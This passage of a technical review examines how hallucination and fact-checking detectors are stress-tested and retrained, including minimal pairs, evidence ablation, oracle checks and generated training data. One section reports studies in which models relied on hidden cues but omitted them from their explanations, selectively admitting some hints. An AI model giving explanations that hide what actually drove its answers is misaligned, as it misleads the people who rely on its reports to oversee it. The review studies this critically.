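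Naik and colleagues used the negation test to check their idea that words like "not" push models toward "contradiction". Accuracy fell by about 23 points on average, but wrong "contradiction" verdicts didn't increase. The models wrongly answered "neutral" more often instead, so the extra words probably mattered more than the "not".

*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020) repeated the tests on three newer models. BERT and RoBERTa had similar scores on the word-overlap test, 61% and 64%, but made opposite errors. BERT mostly answered "neutral" when the source supported the claim, while RoBERTa mostly accepted claims that the source left open. The third model, XLNet, lost about 20 points when the phrase appeared once in the claim, but recovered almost completely with more copies. If low overlap had caused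 the errors, more copies should have made them worse.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A model may fail a stress test because it can't handle that type of example or because its training data contained none. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell these causes apart. They tested a trained model on its original test and on a stress test, then trained it further on a small number of stress-test examples, up to 1,000. They stopped when accuracy on a separate set of original examples no longer improved, then ran both tests again.

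| Stress-test score after fine-tuning | Original score | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to about the original level | Stays the same | The training data lacked this type of example |
| Stays low | Stays the same | The model can't learn the type this way |
| Usually rises | Falls | The stress test has quirks of its own, such as a different mix of labels or a giveaway phrase |

The word-overlap and negation stress tests gave the first result. ESIM, one of the two models tested, closed more than 90% of the gap between its stress-test and original scores with only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of its original training set.

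But even if fine-tuning closes the gap, the model may only have learned to ignore one phrase. Naik and colleagues had retrained a different model on many examples containing "and false is not true". Its accuracy on test examples with that phrase rose from 51% to 69%, but it scored only 49% when the added phrase was "green is not red". A sound inoculation test therefore needs examples of the same type, worded in ways the model didn't see during fine-tuning.

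Spelling errors and long sources gave the second result. The model might still learn to handle them with more examples or a different training method. The long-source result is also weak evidence about ESIM, because ESIM's accuracy on that test started only 2.5 points below its original score.

On numerical reasoning, ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples and the other model with 750, but both got substantially worse on the original test. Liu and colleagues doubted that a model could learn to reason about quantities from so few examples, so they looked for a shortcut. They found that three rules could label 82% of the numerical reasoning test correctly without comparing any numbers. The rules only check whether "more than" or "less than" appears in the premise, in the hypothesis or in neither. The improved score alone is therefore not evidence that a model has learned to reason about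 numbers.

The method also needs a reasonable balance of labels. A collection of misses contains only unsupported claims, so a detector fine-tuned on it can score perfectly by rejecting everything. Liu and colleagues left out the antonym test for this reason, since its examples are all labeled "contradiction". To inoculate a detector against a type of miss, an engineer has to add supported claims that resemble the misses as closely as possible.

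### A minimal pair for a wrong count

A minimal pair is two claims that differ in one detail, where the source supports only one of them. Since everything else is the same, any difference between the two verdicts must come from that detail.

Suppose a detector keeps accepting claims like "100 passengers and 5 crew", in which the numbers appear in the source but describe something else. The analyst suspects that it checks only whether each number appears somewhere in the source. The analyst could test this with an invented source such as "The illness affected 40 passengers and 12 crew, and nobody else." The first two claims below are the basic pair, and the other four help distinguish the suspected cause from other possible causes.

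| Claim | Correct verdict | If the detector ignores numbers | If it looks for the number anywhere in the source | If it matches numbers to groups but can't add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 40 passengers fell ill | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Exactly 12 passengers fell ill | Reject | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Exactly 37 passengers fell ill | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Exactly forty passengers fell ill | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept |
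| Exactly 52 people fell ill | Accept | Accept | Reject | Can't tell 52 from 57 |
| Exactly 57 people fell ill | Reject | Accept | Reject | Can't tell 52 from 57 |

The basic pair alone can't identify the cause, because a detector that ignores numbers and one that only looks them up would both accept "12 passengers". The claim about 37 passengers distinguishes the two. The word "exactly" keeps the labels correct, since someone could otherwise argue that if 40 passengers fell ill, then 12 did.

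Another control is a second source, with 12 passengers and 40 crew, that uses the same words and numbers as the first but reverses the correct verdicts for the basic pair. A detector that ignored the source, or only counted shared words, would give each claim the same verdict both times and be right exactly half the time. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) calls tests that keep the claim and swap the evidence "matched counterfactuals". It argues that they are stricter than tests that change both, because the wording of a claim can give away its label.

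One source is not enough, so the analyst would write perhaps 100 sets like this one, varying the topics, the numbers and whether the passengers or the crew come first. The events should be invented, because GPT-4o's results on true and false additions suggest that a detector may otherwise judge from memory. People should also check the labels. When annotators reviewed a sample of Naik and colleagues' number examples, a majority agreed with the automatic label on only 91% of them.

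It is best to score whole pairs, because a detector that accepts everything gets half of the claims right but none of the pairs, and one that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs. It is also useful to compare the detector with a very simple program, such as one of the baselines in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026), which flags a summary if any of its values, with its unit, is missing from the source. If such a program scored as well as the detector, the pairs would be too easy to show that the detector checks what each number counts.

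If the analyst later uses some of the pairs for fine-tuning, all claims about one source should stay together, in either the training set or the test set. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) points out that answers about the same document tend to use similar words and draw on the same passages. A classifier trained on a few of them may therefore recognize the others.

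Another way to test a suspected weakness is to supply the missing ability. If detectors miss wrong totals because they calculate badly, a calculator should help. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) tried this with LLM judges and 553 faults inserted into the evidence for research claims. The judges caught 61.8% of the faults without a calculator and 57.7% with one. But they rarely used the calculator's results, so the lack of improvement doesn't rule out poor arithmetic as the main cause. Putting the correct result in the judges' prompts would be a better test.

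### Taking the evidence away

Minimal pairs test how a detector uses one detail. The simplest way to test whether it uses the source at all is to remove the source. Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, did this with classifiers trained on a language model's activations. On PHANTOM, the set of questions about financial filings, a classifier scored 0.97 (out of 1) on a measure that combines precision and recall. The answer alone, without the question or the filing, accounted for 80.6% of its advantage over guessing. If guessing would score 0.50, for example, the classifier would still score about 0.88 from the answer alone. It had apparently learned mostly what hallucinated answers look like.

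Test sets can offer other shortcuts. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) used a program that only compares the words of the hallucinated and correct answers. It had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, whose prompts contain both answers, but was at chance on RAGTruth, whose prompts don't. None of the 22 detectors tested in the paper, most of which use activations, clearly beat chance on RAGTruth either. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that a spurious correlation in RAGTruth explains much of leading detectors' performance there.

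Passing a removal test can be misleading too. Aspillaga and colleagues tested their three newer models without the premise, and the models scored about 35%, the same as always giving the most common answer. They concluded that the models had learned to relate the two sentences. But a model that has never seen an example without a premise might give one default answer, even if it normally relies partly on the claim's wording. Training a separate model on claims alone would be a better test for clues in the wording.

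Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, removed only the evidence that the model itself had used. A language model judged a claim against numbered sentences and cited the ones it relied on. The team deleted those sentences, asked again, and repeated this for four rounds. Once the evidence is gone, the model should answer "not enough information". They measured how far it did so with

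immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁/a₀,

where a₀ is the share of original verdicts that were correct and a₁ is the share that still matched the original label after the first deletion. A model that always changed its answer would score 100%.

On claims from FEVER, which people wrote to be checked against Wikipedia, GPT-4o mini scored 55%, meaning it kept 45% of its original accuracy after the sentences it had cited were removed. Some of that accuracy is legitimate, because the sentences left may also have supported the claim. That explanation is less convincing for the 22% it still kept after four rounds of removal.

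Deng and colleagues' other results don't support their conclusion that current models rely more on memory than on evidence. After four rounds, GPT-4o mini kept only about 1% of its accuracy on scientific claims and 3% on claims about COVID-19. The model may know more of the facts in FEVER, or the Wikipedia passages may be more repetitive.

Ordinary fine-tuning seemed to make the problem much worse. Fine-tuning a Llama model on FEVER raised its accuracy from 83% to 96% but lowered its immediate sensitivity from 44% to 11%. The training examples all had sufficient evidence, so "not enough information" was never the right answer. The model may have stopped using that answer, whether or not it was relying on memory. Adding copies of the examples with the evidence removed and "not enough information" as the answer raised sensitivity to 99% and lowered accuracy on FEVER by only half a point. By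 the logic of inoculation, this improvement indicates that the original training data lacked this type of example.

The remaining text must not reveal the answer. The evidence in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) consists of articles by professional fact-checkers, who usually state their conclusion. So before the experiment, a language model deletes every sentence that states or strongly implies the verdict.

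### Oracle checks for detectors without a source

Some detectors read only a model's reasoning and final answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses two "oracle" tests to check whether such detectors assess the reasoning. FORCE, which requires knowing the correct answer in advance, replaces the final answer with the correct one and leaves the reasoning unchanged. REMOVE deletes the steps that announce the answer. Each response keeps its original label, so a detector that judges the reasoning should still tell good responses from bad ones.

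Several detectors could not do this. RACE is supposed to assess reasoning as well as answers. On Gemma 3 27B's responses to graduate-level science questions, it had an AUROC of 59 after REMOVE but 24 after FORCE. Guessing would score 50, so after FORCE it usually ranked bad responses as safer than good ones. A detector that counts how often the same answer recurs scored exactly 50 under FORCE in every test, because FORCE makes all the answers identical.

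Zollicoffer and colleagues also built a detector, TRACT, which looks for signs such as increasing hedging and irregular step lengths. Its scores barely changed between the two checks in most tests, largely because it discards the final answer before scoring. But on Amazon Nova Pro's responses to puzzles about tracking objects, it scored 44.6 under both checks, which is worse than guessing. The team therefore describes the checks as necessary but not sufficient.

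### Written reasoning as evidence

Many LLM judges explain their verdicts, and reading these explanations seems a much quicker way to find the cause of a miss. An explanation can show what information a judge had. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave judges claims with evidence on both sides and let them answer "conflicting". One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three judges answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

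Of 150 claims labeled "conflicting", GPT-5.6 Terra gave one-sided verdicts on 44 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 45. Xu then showed each judge the same evidence in a new conversation and asked only whether it contained both support and refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra found both, with quotations, for 29 of its 44 errors, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of its 45. In another experiment, the judges listed the evidence on each side before giving a verdict. About two thirds of these two models' one-sided verdicts contradicted evidence they had just listed.

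Most of these errors seem to arise after the judge has found the evidence, when it chooses a verdict. An analyst who saw only the verdicts might have concluded that the judges overlooked half of the evidence, and tried to improve how they read it. Xu cautions that a judge's ability to find a conflict when asked doesn't prove that it used the conflict in its verdict. Nobody has independently checked the "conflicting" labels.

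The verdict probabilities were uninformative. In 279 responses from another judge, gpt-oss-120b, the chosen verdict always had a probability of at least 0.99998. The judge wrote out its reasoning before giving the verdict, so the text already contained the decision.

Explanations are much less reliable about what caused a verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews experiments in which models used hidden cues to answer questions but left them out of their explanations. Omissions can also be selective. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Word overlap often points to the right verdict, so a detector that relies on it might likewise leave it out of its explanations.

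Asking another language model to check the explanations is unlikely to solve this. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three LLM judges rated explanations of why a system had denied a request. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, but their ratings were barely better than chance at identifying which explanations matched the system's actual reasons.

A better approach is to edit the reasoning and see whether the verdict changes. *Lie to Me* describes earlier experiments that cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. When a detector misquotes the source and then accepts a false claim, an analyst could similarly correct the quotation and have the detector continue from there. If it still accepts the claim, the misquotation probably wasn't the cause.

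## Turning missed types into training data and testing the retrained detector

Once engineers know which false claims a detector misses, the obvious next step is to train it on more of them. Some researchers collect a detector's errors, count the types and then generate new examples, but most start from a list of types they expect to be hard. Either way, a retrained detector can do very well on claims like those in its new training data but no better than before on the false claims language models actually write.

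### A round of retraining for wrong counts

The engineer begins by choosing a type. The expected benefit of working on type t is roughly

M_t × r_t × h_t,

where M_t is the number of misses of that type in real use, r_t is the fraction of them that retraining is likely to remove, and h_t is a weight for the harm that each one does. In the earlier invented test set with 100 misses, 50 were wrong entities and 30 were wrong numbers. If retraining would remove half of the number misses but only a fifth of the entity misses, it would prevent 15 number misses or 10 entity misses. Numbers should then come first, unless a wrong entity does more than one and a half times as much harm. A small trial of inoculation by fine-tuning can give a rough value for r_t.

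Suppose most of the number misses resemble "100 passengers and 5 crew", where the claim uses a number from the source for the wrong thing. The engineer writes a specification that defines the type as false claims that use a number from the source for the wrong group or give a wrong total. The specification also lists correct claims that the detector must still accept, such as correct totals and numbers written as words.

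As with inoculation, each false claim needs a matching supported example. One way to get these pairs is to write several versions of an invented source, such as "The flood damaged 18 houses and 7 shops, and no other buildings."

| Claim | 18 houses, 7 shops | 7 houses, 18 shops | 18 houses, 10 shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flood damaged exactly 18 houses | Supported | Unsupported | Supported |
| The flood damaged exactly 7 houses | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
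| The flood damaged exactly 25 buildings | Supported | Supported | Unsupported |
| The flood damaged exactly 28 buildings | Unsupported | Unsupported | Supported |

Half of the twelve combinations are supported, and every claim appears with both labels, so its wording can't give the label away.

A program can calculate the labels for sentences as simple as these. If a language model then rewrites the sources to vary their style, someone has to check every label again, because the model may leave out a number or the phrase "no other buildings". In the financial test by Chen, Zhu and Wang, about one in ten attempts to write a hallucination produced a sound answer. Training a detector to reject such answers would teach it to raise false alarms.

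The engineer mixes the checked examples into the ordinary training data so that the detector keeps its ability to handle other cases. Keeping the overall share of unsupported claims the same helps prevent the detector from rejecting more claims in general. The engineer then trains the detector several times with different random seeds, along with a control version that gets the same number of extra ordinary examples instead.

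The engineer needs several sets of claims to test the retrained detector. Flood-style examples about sources held out of training show whether the detector learned the specification. Wrong counts from real answers, collected after the engineer wrote the specification, show whether it also catches this error in real use. With only 20 of these counts, a fall from six misses to three could easily be luck. The engineer also needs other types of hallucination, to check whether the detector has become worse at catching them, and sound answers with many numbers, to check for false alarms.

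New false alarms can easily outweigh the gain from retraining. In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, the detector missed 100 hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the 9,500 sound ones. If 30 of the misses involve wrong numbers and retraining halves those misses, the detector catches 15 more hallucinated answers. If its false-alarm rate also rises from 5% to 6%, it wrongly flags 95 more sound answers.

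### Training on counted errors

In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) started from existing systems' errors. Their detector compares answers to science and mathematics questions with a reference answer, so accepting a wrong answer corresponds to a miss. They collected 1.14 million answers from various language models and had three models judge each answer three times. The nine verdicts were not unanimous in 63,374 cases (63,714 elsewhere in the paper). When more than three verdicts differed from the rest, OpenAI's o3 settled the label by majority vote.

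A language model then proposed an error category for each case, and o3 merged the categories into 15 types.

| Type | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 25.1% |
| Answer does not exactly match the reference | 19.6% |
| Wrong format | 16.1% |
| Incomplete answer | 16.0% |
| Wrong rounding or interval boundaries | 7.8% |
| Defective question or reference answer | 6.0% |
| Nine other types together | 9.4% |

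Rare types had too few examples, so Feng and colleagues had o3 write more. In each prompt, they gave o3 one past mistake and its type, and asked for a new question, reference answer, model answer and correct verdict. The main text reports 10,000 such examples, while an appendix divides them into 2,000 of rare types and 8,000 chosen for difficulty.

Rare types are an odd priority if the goal is to remove the most errors. Eliminating the nine smallest types would remove 9.4% of the cases, while halving the calculation errors would remove 12.5%. The team handled calculation separately by giving one version of the detector a Python interpreter and a unit converter. That was sensible, because a small model is unlikely to become reliable at arithmetic just from more examples.

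The counts are also an imperfect measure of misses because they combine misses with false alarms and leave out any error that all nine verdicts shared. Correct information mixed with incorrect additions, the type closest to a partly true claim, accounts for only 0.7% of the cases, but it might be much more common among the errors that no model detected.

The resulting detectors outperform their base models. On a set of hard cases, the four-billion-parameter version without tools was right 85.4% of the time, compared with 80.3% for its base model. The version with tools scored 91.9%, compared with 84.1% for its base model. To test what the targeted examples contributed, Feng and colleagues trained the version without tools again without the rare-type examples. They report a "marked decline", but leaving out the data with majority-vote labels hurt performance more on two main benchmarks. Reliable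 labels for ordinary disagreements may therefore have mattered more than extra examples of rare types. The experiment also removed examples without replacing them, so the decline may partly reflect a smaller training set.

### MiniCheck's missing evidence

Tang and colleagues expected earlier detectors to miss some sub-claims and to struggle to combine evidence from several sentences, so they designed MiniCheck's training data around these two weaknesses. Real hallucinations with human labels were too scarce to train on, so they used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to generate examples with both difficulties.

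One of their two methods starts with a claim written by a person, such as "Ana Reis is a nurse who lives in Porto" (an invented example).

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into sub-claims: Reis is a nurse, and Reis lives in Porto.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each sub-claim that support it only in combination. For the second, they might be "Reis lives above the Estrela café" and "The Estrela café is in Porto".
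3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences but doesn't state the conclusions. The document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document without one of the sentences, such as the one that places the café in Porto. It then checks that the sub-claim no longer follows from the other sentence of the pair and the remaining sub-claims.
5. The program combines the sub-claims in every possible way and pairs each combination with each document. The document without the café's location still supports "Reis is a nurse", but not any claim that includes Porto.

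A claim with n sub-claims gives 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. If a document lacks the evidence for one sub-claim, it fails to support 2ⁿ⁻¹ of them and supports the other 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1. With three sub-claims, four combinations are unsupported and three are supported. As in the flood example, the same claim is supported by one document and unsupported by another.

These documents can be artificial, so the other method starts from real ones. The program divides an article into three parts, and GPT-4 summarizes each part in a sentence. The program then deletes the sentences of each part one at a time, and a model checks which sub-claims of the summary still have support. The model also checks each summary against the other two parts, which may repeat some of the information in different words.

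Each method produced about 7,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from Adversarial NLI, an older collection of entailment examples. They did not formally measure how many of the generated examples had wrong labels.

Adding the generated examples to the training data raised MiniCheck's average balanced accuracy from 59.9% to 74.7% on ten datasets, mostly of claims written by language models. Leaving out either half of the examples lowered it by only two or three points. Much of the gain came from the threshold, which was fixed at 0.5 for these scores. When the team chose the best threshold for each dataset on separate validation data, the detector scored 69.1% without the generated examples and 75.1% with them. The generated data therefore improved the detector's ability to tell supported from unsupported claims by about six points. Most of the remaining gain came from making 0.5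 a suitable threshold, which is still useful to an engineer who can't tune the threshold for every new use.

### FactCG's longer chains of evidence

In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for what MiniCheck's training data lacked. They used GPT-4o to extract pairs of related entities from documents and counted how many connected relations each supported claim depended on. Suppose a document mentions in different places that Lin founded a clinic, the clinic developed a vaccine, and Kenya approved the vaccine. The claim that Kenya approved a vaccine from Lin's clinic depends on a chain of three relations, or "hops".

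| Relations needed | MiniCheck's claims from real articles | Answers to questions | News summaries | Texts written from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 71.0% | 51.1% | 42.7% | 42.6% |
| Two | 22.6% | 32.9% | 36.6% | 32.1% |
| Three or more | 6.4% | 16.1% | 20.6% | 25.2% |

The last three columns describe claims written by language models in RAGTruth. Long chains were two and a half to four times as common in these claims as in MiniCheck's data. The training data therefore underrepresents long chains, but this doesn't show that detectors miss them more often.

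To fill the gap, Lei and colleagues took questions that require combining several facts from two existing collections and turned them into 14,646 statements paired with documents. They also created 2,068 examples from the articles that MiniCheck had used. A program picked a chain of three or four relations from an article, and GPT-4o wrote a claim that covered the whole chain. GPT-4o then removed one relation from the article to create a second version that didn't fully support the claim. In the example above, it might delete the statement that the clinic developed the vaccine.

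Lei and colleagues added these examples to MiniCheck's training data and retrained three small models. With thresholds tuned for each of eleven datasets, average balanced accuracy rose from 74.1% to 77.2% for DeBERTa, from 75.5% to 76.7% for Flan-T5 and from 74.4% to 75.4% for RoBERTa. GPT-4o scored 75.9%. They think their detector could surpass GPT-4o because no language model judged the labels. But the labels still depend on GPT-4o's edits. If an article mentions a relation twice and GPT-4o deletes only one mention, the claim is labeled unsupported even though the article still supports it.

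They also tested whether their detectors used the whole chain. They took supported Wikipedia claims from WiCE that needed more than one sentence of evidence, and deleted enough sentences that no known set of evidence still supported each claim. A good detector should accept the claim with the full source and reject it after the deletion. The table is calculated from the published scores.

| Model and training data | Accepted with the full source | Accepted both times | Correct both times |
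|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MiniCheck | 71% | 47% | 24% |
| RoBERTa, FactCG | 45% | 21% | 24% |
| DeBERTa, MiniCheck | 70% | 44% | 27% |
| DeBERTa, FactCG | 76% | 42% | 34% |
| Flan-T5, MiniCheck | 78% | 49% | 29% |
| Flan-T5, FactCG | 71% | 39% | 32% |

The results are disappointing for both methods. MiniCheck's generated training examples included many documents with a piece of evidence removed, yet when evidence was deleted in testing, its detectors still accepted most of the claims they had accepted before. FactCG's data helped DeBERTa accept more supported claims and judge more pairs correctly.

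RoBERTa mostly became more likely to reject claims. It rejected 55% of the supported claims, up from 29%, and judged no more pairs correctly than before. Lei and colleagues describe this as an improvement because, of the supported claims that the detector accepted, the share it rejected after the deletion rose from 34% to 54%. That measure excludes the supported claims that the detector no longer accepted, so it doesn't count the many new false alarms on this test.

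### Longer lists of error types

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, tried to cover 11 types of hallucination at once, including contradictions, unsupported additions, omissions and invented entities. GPT-4o altered correct answers to produce each type, then checked the altered answers against written criteria, and 82% passed. The team trained Qwen2.5 models on about 90,000 examples to name the type, mark the error and correct it. On the team's own test set, the 14-billion-parameter version correctly judged whether an answer contained a hallucination 89.1% of the time, compared with 63.1% for GPT-4o.

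The automatic check did not ensure good examples. When Xu and colleagues reviewed 1,240 of the generated examples for this test set, only 66% met all the criteria. Many of the rest may have been hallucinations of a different type, in which case their yes-or-no labels were still correct. Training on unfiltered data lowered the score for naming types from 76.3 to 75.6.

More training examples also failed to fix errors caused by missing knowledge. Four types of factual error had about 9,000 training examples each, more than any other type, but the detector correctly identified only 32% of errors in recalling a fact and 17% of errors in which facts were confused or misinterpreted. When Xu and colleagues supplied passages from Wikipedia, the F1 score for confused facts nearly doubled, from 27 to 52, but the score for recall errors barely changed.

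*InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) creates training data by altering correct summaries in nine ways, several of which match known weaknesses of detectors. One turns a forecast into a fact, so that "The company forecast growth" becomes "The company grew". Another merges two sentences and attributes everything in them to one subject. The 15,660 training examples include the relevant evidence, an explanation and a correction. Reviewers agreed that 95% of the hallucinations in a sample of 100 were valid. On the team's own test, a retrained Qwen3-8B scored 92.3% on naming the error type, compared with about 50% for the original model given a prompt and one example.

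In *From Detection to Diagnosis*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector, HDM-4B-RL, on 18,453 examples built from Wikipedia. They swapped entities, changed steps in chains of reasoning, added or deleted source text, and replaced exact figures with vague ones. One example changes "3,900 people" to "nearly 4,000 people", which they consider not strictly faithful, though most readers would accept it. Training a detector to reject such rounding might produce more of the false alarms over "approximately" and "roughly" that Guo and colleagues found in financial answers.

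Liu and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for a correct verdict, locating the error and using the right output format. Its average F1 on seven datasets rose from 76.7 to 79.7. They also report that recall rose by 4.6 points and conclude that the model finds more hallucinations. But their recall is an average over hallucinated and correct answers, which equals accuracy on datasets with equal numbers of each, so fewer false alarms could have produced the same increase.

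Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, focused on filtering existing data, including FactCG's. A large DeepSeek model wrote an explanation and a verdict for each claim. They discarded an example if the verdict contradicted the existing label, if the explanation didn't raise the probability that the model being trained assigned to the correct label, or if the example didn't help that model with a varied set of other claims. They trained the detector on the remaining examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct verdicts and for explanations that led a weaker model to the correct verdict. The eight-billion-parameter detector outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3 on average over 12 datasets.

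Discarding disagreements removes wrong labels, but it also removes the claims that the DeepSeek model misjudged, which may be the most useful for training. Si and colleagues recognize that this filter can leave too many easy examples, and they added the test of variety partly to compensate, but that test can only be applied to the examples that remain. The reward for explanations also has a weakness, because an explanation that merely stated the correct verdict could lead the weaker model to it.

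### Generated errors and natural errors

Two of these detectors lost most of their advantage on summaries that contain natural errors. HAD's scores below are for deciding whether a text contains a hallucination, and InFi-Check's are for naming the type of error.

| Detector | Team's own test of generated errors | Natural errors in summaries |
|---|---|---|
| HAD, 14 billion parameters | 89.1% | 51.9% (*FaithBench*) |
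| GPT-4o, same task | 63.1% | 56.3% (*FaithBench*) |
| InFi-Check, based on Qwen3-8B | 92.3% | 38.7% (FRANK) |
| GPT-4o, same task | 64.7% | 31.8% (FRANK) |

The natural tests are harder in other ways. *FaithBench* consists of cases on which earlier detectors disagreed. FRANK's summaries can contain several errors, and the scoring requires a detector to identify each one, although InFi-Check was trained on one error at a time. Comparing each detector with GPT-4o is therefore more informative than comparing its own two scores. HAD went from 26 points ahead of GPT-4o to four points behind. InFi-Check stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 28 points to seven.

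Using another team's test doesn't solve this problem if the errors in it were also generated. Xu and colleagues cite good results on HaluEval as evidence that HAD is robust, but a language model wrote most of HaluEval's hallucinations on request. HAD beat GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 on the three parts built this way but lost to both on the fourth, which contains ordinary responses from language models. This fits what Chen and colleagues found earlier, that a classifier could be almost perfect on HaluEval and much worse on natural hallucinations.

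One experiment in *InFi-Check* suggests that training on generated errors can even make a detector worse. Bai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same examples as their full detector, but with only two labels, "hallucinated" and "no error". The last column shows the average F1 on six datasets, mostly of claims written by language models.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Own test | FRANK | Six other datasets |
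|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 51.2 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Trained with two labels | 82.7 | 72.0 | 69.9 |
| Trained with types, evidence and explanations | 92.3 | 80.8 | 83.7 |

Training with two labels added more than 30 points on generated errors, but nothing on FRANK, and it lowered the average on the other six datasets. An engineer who looked only at the results on generated errors would have replaced a better detector with a worse one. The full version did improve on natural errors, which Bai and colleagues credit to both the detailed types and the sentence-by-sentence analysis. Other tests in the paper support the credit given to the analysis, since removing the evidence or the explanations from the output greatly reduced performance even when the detector still had to name the type.

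### Losses on other types

A detector's average accuracy can improve after retraining even as its accuracy on some error types falls. On FRANK, InFi-Check's training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy at identifying wrong circumstances, such as times and places, from 13% to 49%, but lowered its accuracy on wrong predicates from 59% to 42%. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on wrong predicates also fell, from 44% to 28%. On InFi-Check's own test, both models became much better at identifying wrong predicates. In some of the cases lost on FRANK, the detectors may still have noticed the error but assigned it to another type.

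HDM-4B-RL improved by 8.8 points on HaluEval and 7.2 on RAGTruth, together almost four fifths of its total gain. It lost 1.8 points on DROP, a set of questions that often require counting or arithmetic, even though its training data included mathematical reasoning.

FactCG's effects also varied by dataset. When Lei and colleagues left out the training examples made from existing questions, DeBERTa's score fell by 4.6 points on WiCE but rose by 2.7 on a set of answers to search queries. The average over all eleven datasets changed by less than 0.1. Whether to include these examples therefore depends on the kinds of claim the detector will check.

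### One training run or several

Training the same model twice on the same data can produce different detectors, because the order of the examples and some of the initial weights are random. Lei and colleagues ran each experiment once because of the cost, but their results still give a rough idea of the variation. When they left out all of FactCG's new examples, they were essentially training on MiniCheck's data again. DeBERTa and Flan-T5 then scored within about 0.1 points of the published MiniCheck models, while RoBERTa scored about 0.9 points lower.

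That difference matters because RoBERTa's reported gain from FactCG was only 1.0 point, or 1.9 points against the team's own rerun. Small differences in the training setup may explain part of the gap, but neither figure should be taken as precise.

DeBERTa's gain of 3.1 points is harder to dismiss, but almost a third of it comes from one dataset of news summaries, where balanced accuracy rose by ten points. That dataset has only about 56 unsupported claims, so catching one more of them raises balanced accuracy by almost a point. The average gain on the other ten datasets is about 2.4 points.

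Training the detector five times with the new data and five times without it would give a much better estimate of the data's effect. The engineer should report all ten results and use separate validation data to choose which detector to release. Picking the run with the best test score would make the new data look more useful than it is.

### Targeted data or just more data

A retrained detector may improve because the new examples target its weaknesses or simply because it was trained on more examples. The studies above mostly compare a detector trained with the new data to one trained without it, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

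Tang and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison. They generated simpler training sets of the same size, 7,000 examples each, either by asking GPT-4 directly for documents that did or did not support a claim or by inserting errors into summaries. Detectors trained on the simpler data did not learn to check several sub-claims and combine sentences, and one scored below chance on a test of these skills. Detectors trained on 7,000 of the carefully built examples also beat one trained on 163,000 examples from Adversarial NLI. This is good evidence that how the examples are built matters more than how many there are. But the test examples were also generated, using the other of MiniCheck's two methods, which shares many steps with the one used for training.

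In a smaller comparison, Lei and colleagues tested claims based on simple chains of relations against claims based on branching networks. Chains gave results 0.1 to 0.7 points better, a difference that could be due to variation between runs.

For wrong counts, a convincing experiment would compare three detectors: one trained on the original data, one trained on that data plus 1,000 examples of wrong counts and their twins, and one trained on the original data plus 1,000 ordinary examples with the same balance of labels. Targeting wrong counts would have worked if, over several training runs, the second detector caught more naturally occurring wrong counts than the third at the same false-alarm rate.

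### Repeating the round

Retraining changes which claims a detector misses, so misses collected earlier gradually become less useful. Nie and colleagues collected the data for *Adversarial NLI* (2020) in three rounds. In each round, people wrote claims intended to fool an entailment model, and other people checked the claims that succeeded. Between rounds, the researchers trained a stronger model on the results, which people then tried to fool in the next round.

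When Tang and colleagues used this collection for MiniCheck, they kept only the 21,000 training examples that a model had got wrong. A detector trained on these alone scored 59.9%, close to the 61.4% of a similar one trained on all 163,000. Examples that a model has got wrong may therefore be more useful for training than examples it already handles. Both scores were far below MiniCheck's 74.7%, so past errors on a different kind of text could not replace training examples similar to what the detector would have to check.

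Feng and colleagues automated a similar process for the version of their detector that uses tools. In each of four rounds, o3 wrote new problems based on the current hard cases, and the detector judged them. The team kept only the problems the detector got wrong, 9,456 in total.

Keeping only the examples the detector appears to fail on also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose a model writes 1,000 examples and mislabels 30 of them, and the detector judges 90% of the examples correctly. It makes 97 real errors on the 970 examples with correct labels. It also appears to fail on 27 of the 30 mislabeled examples, because its correct verdicts contradict their labels. Wrong labels make up 3% of the examples written but 22% of those kept, and training on these labels would teach the detector to make mistakes. The human checks in *Adversarial NLI* guard against this, and an automated loop needs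 an equivalent check.

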